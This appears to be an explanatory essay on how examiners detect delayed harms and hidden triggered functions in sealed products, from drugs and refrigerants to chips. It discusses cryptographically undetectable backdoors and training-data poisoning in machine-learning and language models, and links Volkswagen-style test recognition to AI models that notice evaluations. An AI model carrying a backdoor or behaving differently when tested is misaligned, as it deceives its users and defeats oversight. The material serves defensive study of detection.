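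Herbst and his colleagues succeeded because they started from the disease, which was so rare in young women that eight cases were enough to warrant investigation. DES also seems to have modestly raised the risk of breast cancer in the mothers, but breast cancer is common, and researchers did not establish that link with any confidence until the 1980s.

### Harm that reaches both groups

Around 1930 the chemist Thomas Midgley and his colleagues at General Motors developed chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) for refrigerators. Earlier refrigerants such as ammonia and sulfur dioxide poisoned people when they leaked. CFCs were not toxic and did not burn, which Midgley showed to an audience of chemists by inhaling some and blowing out a candle.

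If a randomized trial gave 10,000 households CFC refrigerators and another 10,000 ammonia ones, the CFC households would come out healthier. But leaked CFCs drift up to the stratosphere, where sunlight breaks them apart and frees chlorine. The chlorine destroys ozone, which screens out much of the sun's ultraviolet light. Any extra skin cancers would fall equally on both groups, so the trial would show no difference in skin cancer between them.

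Adding more households would have increased the damage without making it appear in the comparison. Comparing everyone's health before and after wouldn't have helped either, because 10,000 refrigerators hold too little gas to affect the ozone layer measurably. The harm came from decades of production for the whole world. A new antibiotic raises a similar problem, because bacteria that become resistant to it can spread to people who never took it.

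Scientists found the danger of CFCs by working out where the gases would go. In 1974 Mario Molina and F. Sherwood Rowland pointed out that nothing in the lower atmosphere destroys CFCs, so they must eventually rise high enough for ultraviolet light to break them apart. The chemical stability that made them safe in a kitchen also let them rise that far. Known chemistry implied that each chlorine atom freed this way would destroy many thousands of ozone molecules.

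In 1985 Joseph Farman, Brian Gardiner and Jonathan Shanklin reported that the spring ozone layer over their Antarctic station had thinned by about a third. Nobody had predicted such a sudden loss there, and chemists later traced it to reactions on cloud particles. Molina and Rowland's theory was incomplete, but it had given people a reason to worry in 1974.

### Ten thousand copies of one design

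In 2015 the US Federal Aviation Administration warned airlines about a flaw in the Boeing 787. A time counter in the software that controlled its generators overflowed after 248 days of continuous power. If the four main control units had been started at the same time, they would all shut down at once, and the plane would lose its AC electrical power, even in flight.

Suppose an examiner had run 10,000 of these units for 200 days without a failure. That is 48 million hours, so the rule of three would put the failure rate below one per 16 million hours, but all 10,000 units would stop seven weeks later.

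Engineers call this a common-cause failure, in which many units fail at once because they share a flaw. The rule of three assumes that units fail independently. If the units share all their flaws, the examiner has tested one design once. Setting n = 1 in the formula gives p = 0.95, so the clean result is compatible with as many as 95 percent of the maker's designs being bad. If flaws instead affect whole batches and the 10,000 units come from 20 batches, the examiner has 20 trials, and as many as 14 percent of batches could still be bad.

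The examiner can improve on this by testing units made in different factories and at different times, and by running them in different climates and for different lengths of time. Varying the units helps catch manufacturing mistakes. A design mistake is in every unit, so only varying the conditions might expose it. This is less of a problem in drug trials because the patients differ, even though the pills are identical.

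Adding a backup unit doesn't solve the problem. *Sustained Habitation Beyond Earth* (2026), a preprint on keeping people alive in space, points out that identical backup units are not independent if the same contamination or software defect can reach them all. Contamination can also shorten the time the crew can survive on reserves while making the repair take longer.

Engineers have tried to get around this by asking separate teams to write different versions of a program and having the versions vote on the output. Butler and Finelli show how much this would help if the versions failed independently. If each of three versions failed on one input in a million, at least two would fail together on only about three inputs in a trillion. But programmers tend to make mistakes in the same difficult places. When John Knight and Nancy Leveson had 27 versions of one program written and ran each on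 a million inputs, the versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent.

Worse, a test can show that versions fail together but can hardly show that they don't. Suppose each version fails once in 100,000 hours and joint failures happen once in ten million hours, 1,000 times as often as independence implies. According to Butler and Finelli, the examiner could test for 100 years and probably never see a joint failure. The examiner might then wrongly conclude that the versions fail independently.

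An examiner who only suspects that the tests are linked should also trust a clean record less. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) considers examiners who think the results might be positively correlated, so that a failure makes another more likely and successes come in long runs. It calculates the lowest confidence in the product that fits the examiner's beliefs. In the first example, the examiner starts out 75 percent sure that the system fails on no more than one demand in 100,000, and wants to show that it fails on no more than one in 10,000. As clean tests accumulate, this lowest confidence rises for a while and then begins to fall.

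More failure-free tests can reduce an examiner's confidence because a very long run without failure could come from an excellent product, but also from tests that are too easy or an oracle that misses failures. After enough clean tests, more of the same can't show which explanation is right. If the product might have no faults at all, as a simple safety system might, clean tests never reduce confidence, though they still can't raise it beyond a certain point. Under their formula, an examiner who begins 70 percent sure that the system is perfect, with a 10 percent suspicion that the tests are positively correlated, can never become more than about 87.5 percent sure.

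Self-driving cars pose a milder version of the problem. Developers often count miles without a fatal accident as if every mile were alike. *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* (2025) notes that miles may not be alike when the software changes or the car moves to new surroundings. For example, a million miles in dry weather without a fatal accident are weak evidence that the car is safe in snow.

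### What understanding a product adds

Airliners are very safe, though nobody test-flew them for three billion hours before release. *Sustained Habitation Beyond Earth* describes how aviation and nuclear engineers combine tests with an analysis of what could break and what would follow. The preprint gives the example of a fault that occurs about once in ten years. If the designers will accept one disaster from that fault in 10,000 years, the crew or the equipment may fail to recover from it at most once in 1,000 times. Engineers can test recovery by causing the fault deliberately. By the rule of three, about 3,000 such tests without a failed recovery would be enough, and they would take far less time than waiting for 3,000 faults to happen.

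The method depends on knowing which faults can occur, being able to cause them, and knowing which parts fail independently. Butler and Finelli accept that two computers in separate housings with separate power supplies will probably fail independently from physical wear. Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, argue that testing alone is never enough when very high confidence is needed, and that engineers must thoroughly understand the inner workings of the critical parts. By that standard, a guardian's sealed product couldn't qualify for the most dangerous jobs.

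Pharmacologists use mechanisms in a similar way. The hay fever drug terfenadine occasionally caused a fatal heart rhythm, especially when patients took it with ketoconazole, the same antifungal that interferes with dronedarone. Researchers traced the problem to a channel in heart cells called hERG, and terfenadine left the American market in 1998. Companies now test new drugs on that channel in the laboratory and check a few dozen volunteers for a small delay in the heart's electrical recovery after each beat. If a drug killed one user in 100,000 this way, detecting the risk by counting deaths would require testing it on about 300,000 people.

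An understanding of the product can of course be mistaken. Strigini (2025), in *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight*, gives a simple illustration. Suppose 90 percent of newly certified airliner models really have an accident rate of one in ten million flights or better, but 10 percent turn out much worse, at one in 100. A passenger on a new model then faces a risk of up to about one in 1,000:

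0.9 × 0.0000001 + 0.1 × 0.01 ≈ 0.001.

The examiner's estimate of the risk depends almost entirely on how likely the examiner thinks it is that the guardian is mistaken or lying. The estimate would barely change if the guardian's analysis put the risk at one in a trillion instead of one in a billion.

The examiner's own tests are useful as a fallback. If they support a rate of one in 10,000 even when the maker's analysis is wrong, the passenger's risk falls from one in 1,000 to about one in 100,000. Strigini recommends such backup claims and notes that regulators already like to see them.

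### Substitutes for a known mechanism

An examiner who doesn't know where to look for harm can look in more places or for longer, for example by testing the product on animals. Rats live for two or three years, so researchers can follow them through most of their lives and watch their offspring grow up. In the late 1930s, before doctors began giving the synthetic estrogen DES to large numbers of pregnant women, experiments linked estrogens to cancers in mice and to malformed reproductive organs in the offspring of rats.

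Animal studies are small, however. A standard cancer study has 50 animals of each sex at each dose, and by the rule of three a clean result in 50 animals can't rule out a harm that affects 6 percent. Researchers compensate by giving doses far above what people would take, then have to guess how much lower the risk is at ordinary doses. Species also react differently. Thalidomide, a sedative that caused severe birth defects in about 10,000 children around 1960, does little to the offspring of most rats and mice. In 2006 six volunteers in London received the experimental antibody TGN1412 at one five-hundredth of a dose that monkeys had tolerated, and all six became critically ill. Researchers later found that some of the monkeys' immune cells lack the molecule that the antibody activates in people. An examiner who doesn't know the mechanism can only test several species and hope that one reacts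 as people do.

Accelerated testing compresses years of use into weeks. If the guardian's battery charges in one minute and can safely discharge in ten, a laboratory could put it through ten years of daily charging in about four weeks. The laboratory could also age the materials faster by storing batteries at a high temperature. Many chemical reactions roughly double in speed with every 10-degree Celsius rise, so storage at 65 degrees would reproduce five years of aging at 25 degrees in under four months.

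The doubling is a rule of thumb that doesn't apply to every process. *Sustained Habitation Beyond Earth* says that accelerated tests are informative only if speeding up the process doesn't change the failure mechanism. At 65 degrees a seal might soften as it never would on a desk, or a slow reaction that matters at 25 degrees might hardly speed up. An examiner can store batteries at several temperatures and check whether they age in a regular pattern. This would reveal some unexpected behavior, but it could miss a fault that depends on the calendar or on moisture.

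Accelerated testing saves more time the longer a product sits idle in normal use. Butler and Finelli found that a system that acts once a day and takes a tenth of a second to test could be checked against their strict target in about 16 months. A flight computer already handles ten or more inputs a second, so it has no idle time to cut out.

Broad screening means measuring many things in the hope that one of them reveals a danger. Laboratories can test a drug of unknown mechanism against a panel of proteins linked to past side effects, including hERG, check whether it damages the DNA of bacteria, and take hundreds of measurements from every patient's blood. For the guardian's battery, examiners could collect everything that leaks from the case, including gas, radiation and metal dust, and measure how long it lasts in air, water and living things. An examiner could have done this with CFCs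 without knowing how a refrigerator works, and their long life in the air would have been a reason to ask where they ended up.

Screening mostly finds dangers that resemble known ones. DES usually passes the standard bacterial test because, unlike many other carcinogens, it doesn't cause cancer by directly mutating DNA. Screening also produces false alarms. If an examiner compares 1,000 measurements between two groups and flags every difference that chance would produce one time in 20, about 50 will look alarming even if the drug is harmless. Requiring stronger evidence for each difference removes most of these false alarms but also hides small real effects. Some alarms are true but unimportant. The heart drug verapamil blocks the hERG channel, yet it rarely causes the fatal rhythm because it also blocks calcium channels, so someone who knew only the hERG result might have rejected a useful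 drug.

The reliability of a risk estimate also depends on how much detail the examiner records. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) considers a self-driving car's safety monitor, which can fail by braking for no reason or by not braking when it should. It finds that counting failures without recording which kind occurred can lead to dangerously optimistic conclusions, even when the assessor tries to use the counts cautiously. A drug trial that recorded only the number of "serious events" would have the same weakness.

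The most direct way to find delayed harm is to follow the people in the trial, and their children, for decades. For DES, this would have taken 20 years and a trial several times larger than Chicago's to have a good chance of seeing even one cancer. People move away or stop answering letters. The comparison group also tends to disappear once a product proves useful. Within months of the first COVID-19 vaccine trials, companies offered the vaccine to the people who had received a placebo. Follow-up also misses harms that reach both groups unless somebody monitors the air, the water and the people outside the trial.

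Delaying release can also do harm. If a guardian's vaccine would save a million lives a year, 20 years of follow-up before release would lead to 20 million preventable deaths, far more than the 800,000 deaths that a clean trial of 30,000 people cannot rule out. An examiner who cares about the total number of deaths would therefore release the vaccine early, preferably to a limited number of people at first, and keep monitoring them. A slightly better battery would save few lives, so a few more years of testing would do little harm.

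## Looking for hidden functions by running the product

Testers can use a clean test record to put an upper limit on how often a side effect occurs, but not on how often a hidden function acts, because the maker decides when that happens.

An examiner who looks for a hidden function by running the product has to find the input that triggers it, and measuring a rate won't help. In the 1950s, mathematicians began working out how long such a search has to be.

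### Machines with an unknown number of states

In *Gedanken-experiments on Sequential Machines* (1956), Edward Moore studied what an experimenter can learn about a sealed machine by feeding it inputs and watching the outputs. His machines have a finite number of internal conditions, called states. When a machine in state s receives input a, it produces output λ(s, a) and moves to state δ(s, a). The state is the machine's only record of its past.

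Ignoring wear, a battery with no hidden function responds to every charge in the same way, so it has only one state with respect to charging. A battery designed to burn at its 500th charge has 500 states, one for each number of charges it may already have had, from 0 to 499. The two behave identically for the first 499 charges. An examiner who charges the second battery 500 times will see the fire, but a battery with 501 states, designed to burn at its 501st charge, would pass the same test.

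Moore proved that for any experiment on a machine, some different machine would have given exactly the same outputs. Lee and Yannakakis make the same point in *Conformance Testing* about checking a sealed machine against a known design. For any sequence of test inputs, one can easily construct a machine that gives all the correct outputs but isn't equivalent to the design. No finite experiment can therefore identify a machine if the number of its states is unknown.

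According to the Encyclopedia of Mathematics article *Automata, experiments with*, no algorithm can work out by experiment how every machine with an unknown number of states works inside, though a large share of them can be worked out. That is encouraging if the machine is the product of chance or carelessness, but a dishonest maker would choose a machine that can't be worked out.

Testing becomes possible once the examiner can put a limit on the number of states. Given that limit, the method in *Testing Software Design Modeled by Finite-State Machines* (Chow, 1978) is guaranteed to find every error in a program's control structure. The tester gets the machine into a particular state, applies one input and checks the output. Even if the output is correct, the machine may have moved to the wrong state and may misbehave later, so the tester also applies a few short input sequences to which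 each state would respond differently. The tester repeats this for every input in every state.

Chow tried the method with pencil and paper on designs that other engineers had written. One design, for controlling an industrial process, had five states and four possible inputs. Testing it took 48 sequences averaging three inputs each, and they exposed a subtle error that the usual practice of running every branch of the program could have missed.

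The guarantee depends on the limit being right, and Chow acknowledged that "human judgment must be used" to estimate it. In his applications he assumed that the correct version had no more states than the design in front of him. Lee and Yannakakis describe a similar convention of assuming, when testing finished machines, that faults don't add states. That assumption is sensible for manufacturing mistakes, which mostly produce a wrong output or send the machine to the wrong existing state, but a maker who plants a trigger does add states.

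If the machine has no more states than its design, the test is manageable. With a reliable way to return the machine to its starting state, the test's length grows in proportion to pn³, where p is the number of possible inputs and n is the number of states. If all the batteries are alike, a fresh one from the crate would serve as a reset. But *Testing, Optimization, and Games* (Yannakakis, 2006) points out that if the machine may have k states beyond those in the design, the test gets longer by a factor of pᵏ. With two possible inputs, 20 extra states make the test about a million times longer, and 40 make it about a trillion times longer.

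Yannakakis also describes testing as a game between the tester and the system, in which the system may help the tester, oppose the tester or be indifferent. If faults occur at random, the system is indifferent, and a tester who can reset it and keeps repeating the tests will eventually see them. If the system is hostile, the tester needs a strategy that exposes the fault whatever the system does.

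### The combination lock

A combination lock requires this exponential amount of testing. Suppose a sealed box has a keypad with ten digits and opens after the right four digits in a row. It has five states, for zero, one, two, three or four correct digits so far. A wrong digit sends it back towards the start. The box gives no sign of progress, so an examiner can't find the digits one at a time. Even an examiner who knows that the box is a combination lock and how many states it has may still have to try all 10⁴ = 10,000 combinations. In general, a lock with n states and d possible inputs has dⁿ⁻¹ combinations.

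Safecrackers don't have to try every combination because a real lock's clicks give clues to the right one. An examiner may find similar clues by measuring the product's power use or heat, or by opening the case, but these clues aren't available in a black-box test.

Each extra digit adds one state to the lock and multiplies the examiner's work by ten. A lock that opens to one particular string of 128 zeros and ones has 129 states and needs only eight bits of memory to keep track of them. A computer with one gigabyte of memory has eight billion bits. Peleska (2008) notes that hardware always limits the number of states, so an examiner could in principle rely on that limit, but the limit is far too large for a complete test to be practical.

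There are 2¹²⁸ such strings, or about 3.4 × 10³⁸, though each is only as long as 16 typed characters. At a trillion tests a second, trying them all would take about 10¹⁹ years, or nearly 800 million times the age of the universe. On average, the examiner would find the trigger in half that time.

An examiner can also test at random. If each test has a probability q of hitting the trigger, the chance that N tests hit it at least once is

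1 − (1 − q)ᴺ ≈ 1 − e^(−Nq).

For a 95 percent chance, N must be about 3/q, which is the rule of three again. The table assumes that only one string of the given length works and that every test uses a randomly chosen string.

| Length of trigger | Tests for a 95 percent chance of hitting it | Time at a million tests a second | Time at a trillion tests a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 bits | 200,000 | 0.2 seconds | less than a microsecond |
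| 32 bits | 13 billion | 3.6 hours | 0.01 seconds |
| 64 bits | 5.5 × 10¹⁹ | 1.8 million years | 21 months |
| 128 bits | 10³⁹ | 3 × 10²⁵ years | 3 × 10¹⁹ years |

So random testing is a good safeguard against short triggers but practically useless against long ones. A billion random tests would have about one chance in 18 billion of hitting a 64-bit trigger. Few physical products allow close to a million tests a second. If each test takes a minute because the examiner has to charge the guardian's battery in a particular way, the examiner can run about 526,000 tests a year on one unit, and would need about 25,000 units for a 95 percent chance of finding a 32-bit trigger within a year.

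Running the product reveals a hidden function only if the test hits the trigger and the examiner notices the effect. A fire is hard to miss, but a chip that copies a password into a message it was going to send anyway may look normal. If the examiner would notice the effect only one time in ten, the search takes ten times as long on average.

### Guessing where a trigger would be

An examiner is more likely to find a hidden function if they can guess what sort of trigger its maker would choose. Researchers who study hardware Trojans assume that a saboteur would tie the trigger to a rare event inside the chip, because a common event would set the Trojan off during ordinary testing. If they are right, the examiner should cause as many rare events as possible.

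That normally requires the chip's design, which buyers of off-the-shelf processors don't have. *COVERT* (Hasan, Paria and colleagues, 2026) avoided this requirement by studying a different processor. Manufacturers publish a processor's instruction set, the list of commands it accepts, and anyone can download open-source designs that accept the same commands. The researchers ran ordinary programs on one of these open designs in simulation and recorded how often each internal signal was active. They had a language model, a small version of OpenAI's GPT-4.1, write short programs to cause each rare event, such as an attempt to read data from a misaligned address. When a program crashed or failed to cause the event, the system fed the error back to the model, which tried again.

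Finally, they ran the finished programs on simulations of two other processors, treating their designs as unknown. Marocchino accepts the same commands as the first design but organizes the work differently inside. PicoRV32 accepts a different set of commands, so the language model had to translate the programs. The programs caused 253 of 304 rare events (83 percent) on Marocchino and 86 of 101 (85 percent) on PicoRV32.

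Hasan and colleagues call these the rarest 5 percent of events. More exactly, they counted an on-or-off signal as rare if it spent at most 5 percent of the time in its less common state. For signals of several bits, they measured how often the value changed.

They also looked at triggers that need several events at once. The programs set off about 60 percent of these in the part of Marocchino that fetches instructions, and nearly all of them in the parts that decode instructions and do arithmetic. The rarest combinations had a joint rarity of about one in two quadrillion, so random testing would be very unlikely to produce them. Coverage was lower for fetching because the model tended to write short loops, and the missing events needed long programs that jump between distant parts of memory. A better language model might write such programs, but events that depend on a long history are also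 where the theory of state machines predicts trouble.

The method is a useful advance because a buyer could apply it without the manufacturer's help. But the percentages are for events caused in simulation, and the researchers didn't plant Trojans and count how many they caught. They could also look inside the simulated processors to check whether an event had occurred. The examiner of a real sealed chip sees only its outputs, and would miss a Trojan that activates without changing them.

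About one in six rare events never happened in the tests. A hostile maker could download the test programs, which Hasan and colleagues have published, and choose a trigger that they miss, so this coverage would be reasonable only if Trojans' triggers were chosen at random. The researchers also expect coverage to fall when a processor has features that the open design lacks, such as memory protection or error correction. A trigger can also be a particular number in ordinary data. A program that uses the adding circuit would count as covering it even if the circuit never added the pair of numbers that sets off the Trojan.

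To estimate the benefit of running several programs, Hasan and colleagues use the formula 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ), where each p is one program's chance of setting off the trigger. If three programs each have a 50 percent chance, at least one will set it off 87.5 percent of the time. The formula assumes that the programs' chances are independent, but programs that one model writes for one reference design may all miss the same things. The researchers suggest adding random instructions to each program, which would make the programs less alike.

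### How Volkswagen's cars recognized a test

Volkswagen's diesel cars carried software that turned the pollution controls down almost all the time but kept them working when it recognized the official test. The hidden function therefore didn't depend on a rare trigger.

American regulators tested emissions by running a car on rollers in a laboratory while a driver followed a published second-by-second speed curve. According to the notice of violation that the US Environmental Protection Agency sent Volkswagen in September 2015, the company's software detected a test from the car's speed, the air pressure, how long the engine had been running and the position of the steering wheel, which nobody turns when a car is on rollers. When the readings matched a test, the car ran its pollution controls fully. On the road it emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides, gases that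 damage the lungs.

Researchers at West Virginia University had come across the difference in 2013. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a research group, had hired them to measure diesel cars in ordinary driving and expected to show European regulators how clean the American versions were. The researchers put portable instruments in three cars and drove them on highways, in cities and up mountains. A Volkswagen Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides, and a Volkswagen Passat emitted 5 to 20 times the limit. A BMW mostly stayed within the limit. Both Volkswagens passed when California regulators tested them on rollers.

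This didn't settle the matter, since a car can pollute more on a steep hill without any cheating. Volkswagen blamed technical problems and unusual driving conditions, and recalled the cars for a software update that did little to reduce the pollution. It admitted the deception only in September 2015, about 16 months after the West Virginia report came out. By then, regulators were refusing to approve its 2016 models. About 11 million cars worldwide had the cheating software.

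Regulators had made the emissions test easy to recognize by publishing it and running it the same way every time. Volkswagen's engineers could also have the software run the car clean whenever there was any doubt, because nobody complained if it mistook an ordinary drive for a test. Examiners should therefore try to make their tests indistinguishable from use. The same applies to testing AI models that can notice an evaluation. Within days of the notice of violation, the Environmental Protection Agency announced that it would add tests resembling normal driving, without telling manufacturers beforehand what they would be. The European Union began to require on-road measurements for new car models in 2017.

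On-road measurement worked so well because the software had to act on most trips to serve its purpose, which was to spare the owners inconvenience and the company expense by reducing the use of the pollution controls. If a car cheats on 90 percent of its trips, an examiner who measures two ordinary trips chosen at random has a 99 percent chance of catching it. Any hidden function that benefits the maker through ordinary use has to act in ordinary use, so a representative sample will usually include it. A function meant to do damage once doesn't have to act in ordinary use, so the same kind of sample could miss it.

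### Dates, places and coded signals

Even if an examiner could make every test identical to ordinary use, the results would show only how the product behaved up to the day the tests ended. The tests would not reveal a hidden function set to start at a later date.

Examiners can sometimes check for a hidden function that starts on a certain date. If the product gets the date from a network or a user, they can test it with its clock set ten years ahead. If it has its own sealed clock, they can only wait or try to make the clock run fast. A function that starts after a certain number of charges is easier to check for, because batteries wear out. If examiners charge some specimens until the batteries fail, they will have passed every possible count, as long as the trigger depends on the count alone.

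A trigger can also depend on where the product is. In December 2023 three members of Dragon Sector, a Polish group of security researchers, reported that software in trains made by Newag had been keeping them from starting. A rival repair company had hired the group because trains it had overhauled would not move and its mechanics could find nothing wrong. The researchers read the software and said it contained the coordinates of several independent workshops and disabled trains that stood at them for some time. In one train they also found code that, depending on the date, falsely reported a broken compressor. Newag denied adding the code and sued the researchers.

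If the researchers are right, testing on ordinary passenger routes would never have revealed the lock, because the trains didn't visit those workshops while in service. An examiner can look for such locks by feeding a product false location signals, ideally including places the maker has a reason to care about. About 150 million squares one kilometer wide would cover the Earth's land surface, and a laboratory could simulate that many locations for a small electronic device, though probably not for a train.

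A coded signal is the hardest kind of trigger to find, because it can be as long as the maker likes and never has to appear in ordinary use until the maker sends it. It might reach a battery as a pattern of pulses at the terminals, or a program as a strange-looking file. Such a pattern doesn't occur by accident, so the examiner can't find it by sampling ordinary use more carefully and is left with the 128-bit search.

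### Backdoors in machine-learning models

Mathematicians have proved, under precisely stated assumptions, that such searches can be hopeless for machine-learning models. A hidden function with a trigger is called a backdoor. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim, Vaikuntanathan and Zamir, 2022) considers a customer who hires an untrusted company to train a classifier, a program that sorts inputs into categories. A bank might use one to decide which loan applications to approve. The company plants a backdoor that lets anyone with a secret key get an application approved by changing it slightly.

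"Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models" first proves a theorem about black-box tests. The theorem assumes that secure digital signatures exist. These are codes that anyone can check but only the holder of a secret key can produce, and much of the internet's security depends on them. Under this assumption, every classifier has a backdoored version such that no efficient algorithm can find an input on which the two differ by submitting inputs to both and comparing the answers. An algorithm is efficient here if its running time doesn't grow exponentially with the length of the key. The backdoored classifier must also be about as accurate as the clean one, since an examiner who found a difference in accuracy would have found inputs on which they differ.

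The theorem is stronger than the combination-lock argument in one respect, which is that it applies even when the examiner has a trusted, clean copy of the same classifier. The examiner could run the two side by side for years without learning anything from the comparison.

Somebody who could read the whole program might still notice the extra parts. The second theorem addresses this for a few simple training methods in which the company chooses some of the program's numbers at random before training. A dishonest company instead chooses them in a special way. Even given the finished classifier, the training data and the supposedly random numbers, no efficient algorithm can then tell the classifier from one trained honestly by the same method. This result relies on more specific assumptions, that certain problems of finding a faint pattern in noisy data are hard. One of these problems is closely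 related to the lattice problems behind some newer encryption systems.

Nobody has proved any of these assumptions, though cryptographers have tried to break the standard ones for decades. If they hold, Goldwasser and colleagues write, "detecting backdoors in classifiers is impossible". This conclusion is about what a skilled maker can achieve, but most actual backdoors are cruder, and examiners find some of them. The second theorem doesn't cover the large neural networks in commercial use. Later work by Alkis Kalavasis and colleagues (2024) extended the idea to deep networks, but it relies on a powerful kind of program scrambling that is too slow for practical use.

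*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) identifies a limit on data poisoning, in which an attacker plants a backdoor by slipping mislabeled examples into the training data. The model has to learn a rule that separates triggers from ordinary inputs, and it can learn that rule only from those examples. Anyone else with the same number of labeled examples and the same training procedure can therefore train a copy that has learned the rule too. If the rule is too hard to learn from examples, the attacker can't plant the backdoor this way.

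The examiner's copy of the secret rule is about as accurate as the planted backdoor. If the backdoor misses at most 5 percent of triggers and wrongly fires on at most 1 percent of other inputs, the copy will be wrong on at most 5 percent of all inputs. Kaneko tested this prediction on four language models with seven to nine billion parameters. When the rule was simple, the attacker's success and the examiner's reconstruction improved together as the number of examples grew. When the rule was cryptographically hard, neither did better than chance.

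Kaneko's result helps a company that trains its own model on data from strangers, but it is less useful against whoever builds the whole model. It applies only when the secret enters through the labels, and excludes a maker who chooses the random numbers, as in the 2022 work, or writes the secret directly into the finished model. The examiner must also have the full model and a good collection of real triggers. Kaneko expects the triggers to come from deliberate attempts to break the model or from the study of past attacks, so an examiner may have to wait for the hidden function to be used several times. A guardian that planned to use its trigger once would leave no examples to learn from.

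### Protecting users from a trigger that nobody can find

In some cases an examiner can make a backdoor harmless without knowing whether it exists. Goldwasser and three colleagues showed how in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (2025). Suppose a sealed chip is meant to compute a function f for which f(x + r) = f(x) + f(r), such as multiplication by a fixed number. To get f(x), the user picks a random number r, asks the chip for f(x + r) and f(r), and subtracts the second answer from the first. If the arithmetic wraps around after some large number, as hours do on a clock, then x + r is as random as r. The chip never receives x itself, so a backdoor that responds only to x is not triggered.

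If the chip is wrong on one input in a million, this procedure gives a wrong answer at most two times in a million, even when x is the trigger. An examiner can establish the chip's error rate by ordinary random testing. The user needs a source of random numbers that the maker can't predict, and the chip must not change its answers based on earlier questions.

The method depends on the true answers having a simple mathematical form. Goldwasser and colleagues extend it to polynomials and some other functions, but nobody knows of such a form for reading an X-ray or judging a loan. For those tasks, a user might slightly blur the image or round off the numbers before submitting them. This would destroy some triggers, but it would also remove some useful detail, and other triggers might still work.

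Physical products allow a similar precaution. A filter between the charger and the guardian's battery could smooth the current so that no coded pattern of pulses, however long, reaches the terminals. It would also have to smooth the laptop's changing demand for power, which passes through the same terminals. The filter would not protect against a battery that counts its own charges, and it would have to come from someone other than the guardian.

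## Opening the product and comparing it with a trusted reference

A trigger can be too long for any search to find, but an examiner who doesn't know it can still open the product and look for the parts that make the hidden function work. A chip that leaks passwords on command already contains the transistors that detect the command, and a battery that burns on command already contains whatever starts the fire.

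Problems inside an unfamiliar product are hard to recognize because nearly everything in it looks strange, so examiners look for differences from a trusted reference. Chip engineers have developed this method extensively because the company that designed a chip has an exact drawing of what should be in it.

### Inspecting a chip

Most companies that design chips own no factory, so they send a design file to a foundry, a company that manufactures chips for others. Someone at the foundry, or someone who intercepts the file, could change the design. Designers build their chips from standard cells, small ready-made circuits that each do one simple job, such as checking whether two signals are equal. The foundry offers a library of a few hundred cell types, and a chip may contain many thousands of cells. An attacker can discreetly tamper with such a chip by replacing one cell with another of the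 same size.

*Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions* (Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues, 2026) examines how well inspection catches such replacements. Because inspection destroys the chips, the laboratory checks only a few finished ones, chosen at random. Technicians grind and etch away the back of each chip until they reach the layer that holds the transistors. They photograph this layer with a scanning electron microscope, which uses a beam of electrons to show details far too small to see with ordinary light. Software joins the photographs into one large picture, lays the design file over it and cuts out each cell. A cell appears mainly as a pattern of bright dots, which are vias, tiny vertical connections to the wiring. If the pattern doesn't match the type of cell that the file specifies at that spot, the software flags the cell for a person to check.

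The inspectors don't have to run the chip, so a Trojan that would stay dormant for ten years is as easy to find as an active one. They would prefer a method that doesn't destroy their samples, but X-ray images sharp enough for this work have so far required a particle accelerator, and infrared imaging shows less detail.

### Swapped cells on four generations of chips

Dorschel and colleagues started from a test that Endres Puschner and others, including some of the same researchers, published in 2023. One group altered the layouts of four chips, and another had to find the alterations by comparing pictures of the finished chips with the original design files. The chips came from the 90, 65, 40 and 28 nanometer generations of manufacturing, where a smaller number means finer features. Each had six cells of the wrong type. The inspectors found all 18 wrong cells on the chips from the three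 older generations but only three of the six on the 28 nanometer chip, where they also had the most false alarms.

In Ruhr University Bochum's *Detecting manipulations in microchips*, Steffen Becker hoped that machine learning would catch the changes his team had missed. It wasn't clear whether the software, the blurry pictures or the cells themselves were at fault.

Becker and his new colleagues analyzed the same pictures with a different method. The 2023 software had used the first example it found of each cell type as the standard for that type. The new software lines up 50 examples and keeps only the dots that appear in most of them, so a smudge on one photograph doesn't affect the standard. It then compares each cell on the chip with the standards for all types of about the same size, and flags the cell if another type fits clearly better than the one in the design file. An ordinary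 laptop did all the computing. The 28 nanometer chip took about a day, plus two to four hours of work by a person.

| Chip generation | Swaps missed in 2023 | False alarms in 2023 | Swaps missed by the new method | False alarms with the new method | Pairs of cell types with identical dots |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 nm | 0 of 6 | 136 | 0 of 6 | 30 | 1 |
| 65 nm | 0 of 6 | 6 | 0 of 6 | more than 5,000 | 0 |
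| 40 nm | 0 of 6 | 11 | 0 of 6 | 16 | 1 |
| 28 nm | 3 of 6 | 343 | 0 of 6 | 91 | 5 |

The new method caught all 24 swaps. It did worst on the 65 nanometer chip, where it mistook bright flaws in the pictures for dots, and the researchers recommend using the old method alongside it. But the 2023 team had chosen its replacement cells more or less at random, and a real attacker would choose cells that are hard to tell from the originals.

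Dorschel and colleagues compared every pair of cell types that have the same width but do different jobs. Five pairs had identical patterns of dots at 28 nanometers, as did one pair at 90 nanometers and one at 40. In most of these pairs, one cell outputs the opposite of the other. For example, one passes a signal on unchanged and the other reverses it. The researchers worked out that their software would miss most swaps between the members of an identical pair. The 65 nanometer library had no identical pair, but the method would still miss about half of the swaps for two of its ten most similar pairs.

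So Becker's hope came true for the three swaps that the team had missed, but it can't for the identical pairs, because a program that looks at dots can't tell apart two cells with the same dots. Other features in the pictures helped little. Sharper pictures would remove noise, but the researchers found that the cells themselves become more alike as chips get finer. They had only one library at 28 nanometers, so it is a guess that the trend continues below that size, though a worrying one, since the most advanced chips on sale are now several generations smaller.

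To find out how much damage such swaps could do, the team altered the layout of a small open-source processor. Replacing a few cells with their look-alikes made the processor give every program the highest level of access, so any program could have read the encryption keys stored on it. Nobody manufactured the altered processor. The Trojan also had no trigger, so a tester who checked whether an ordinary program could reach protected memory would have noticed the problem at once. According to Dorschel and colleagues, a version that waited for a trigger would need many more changes, each giving inspectors another chance to detect it.

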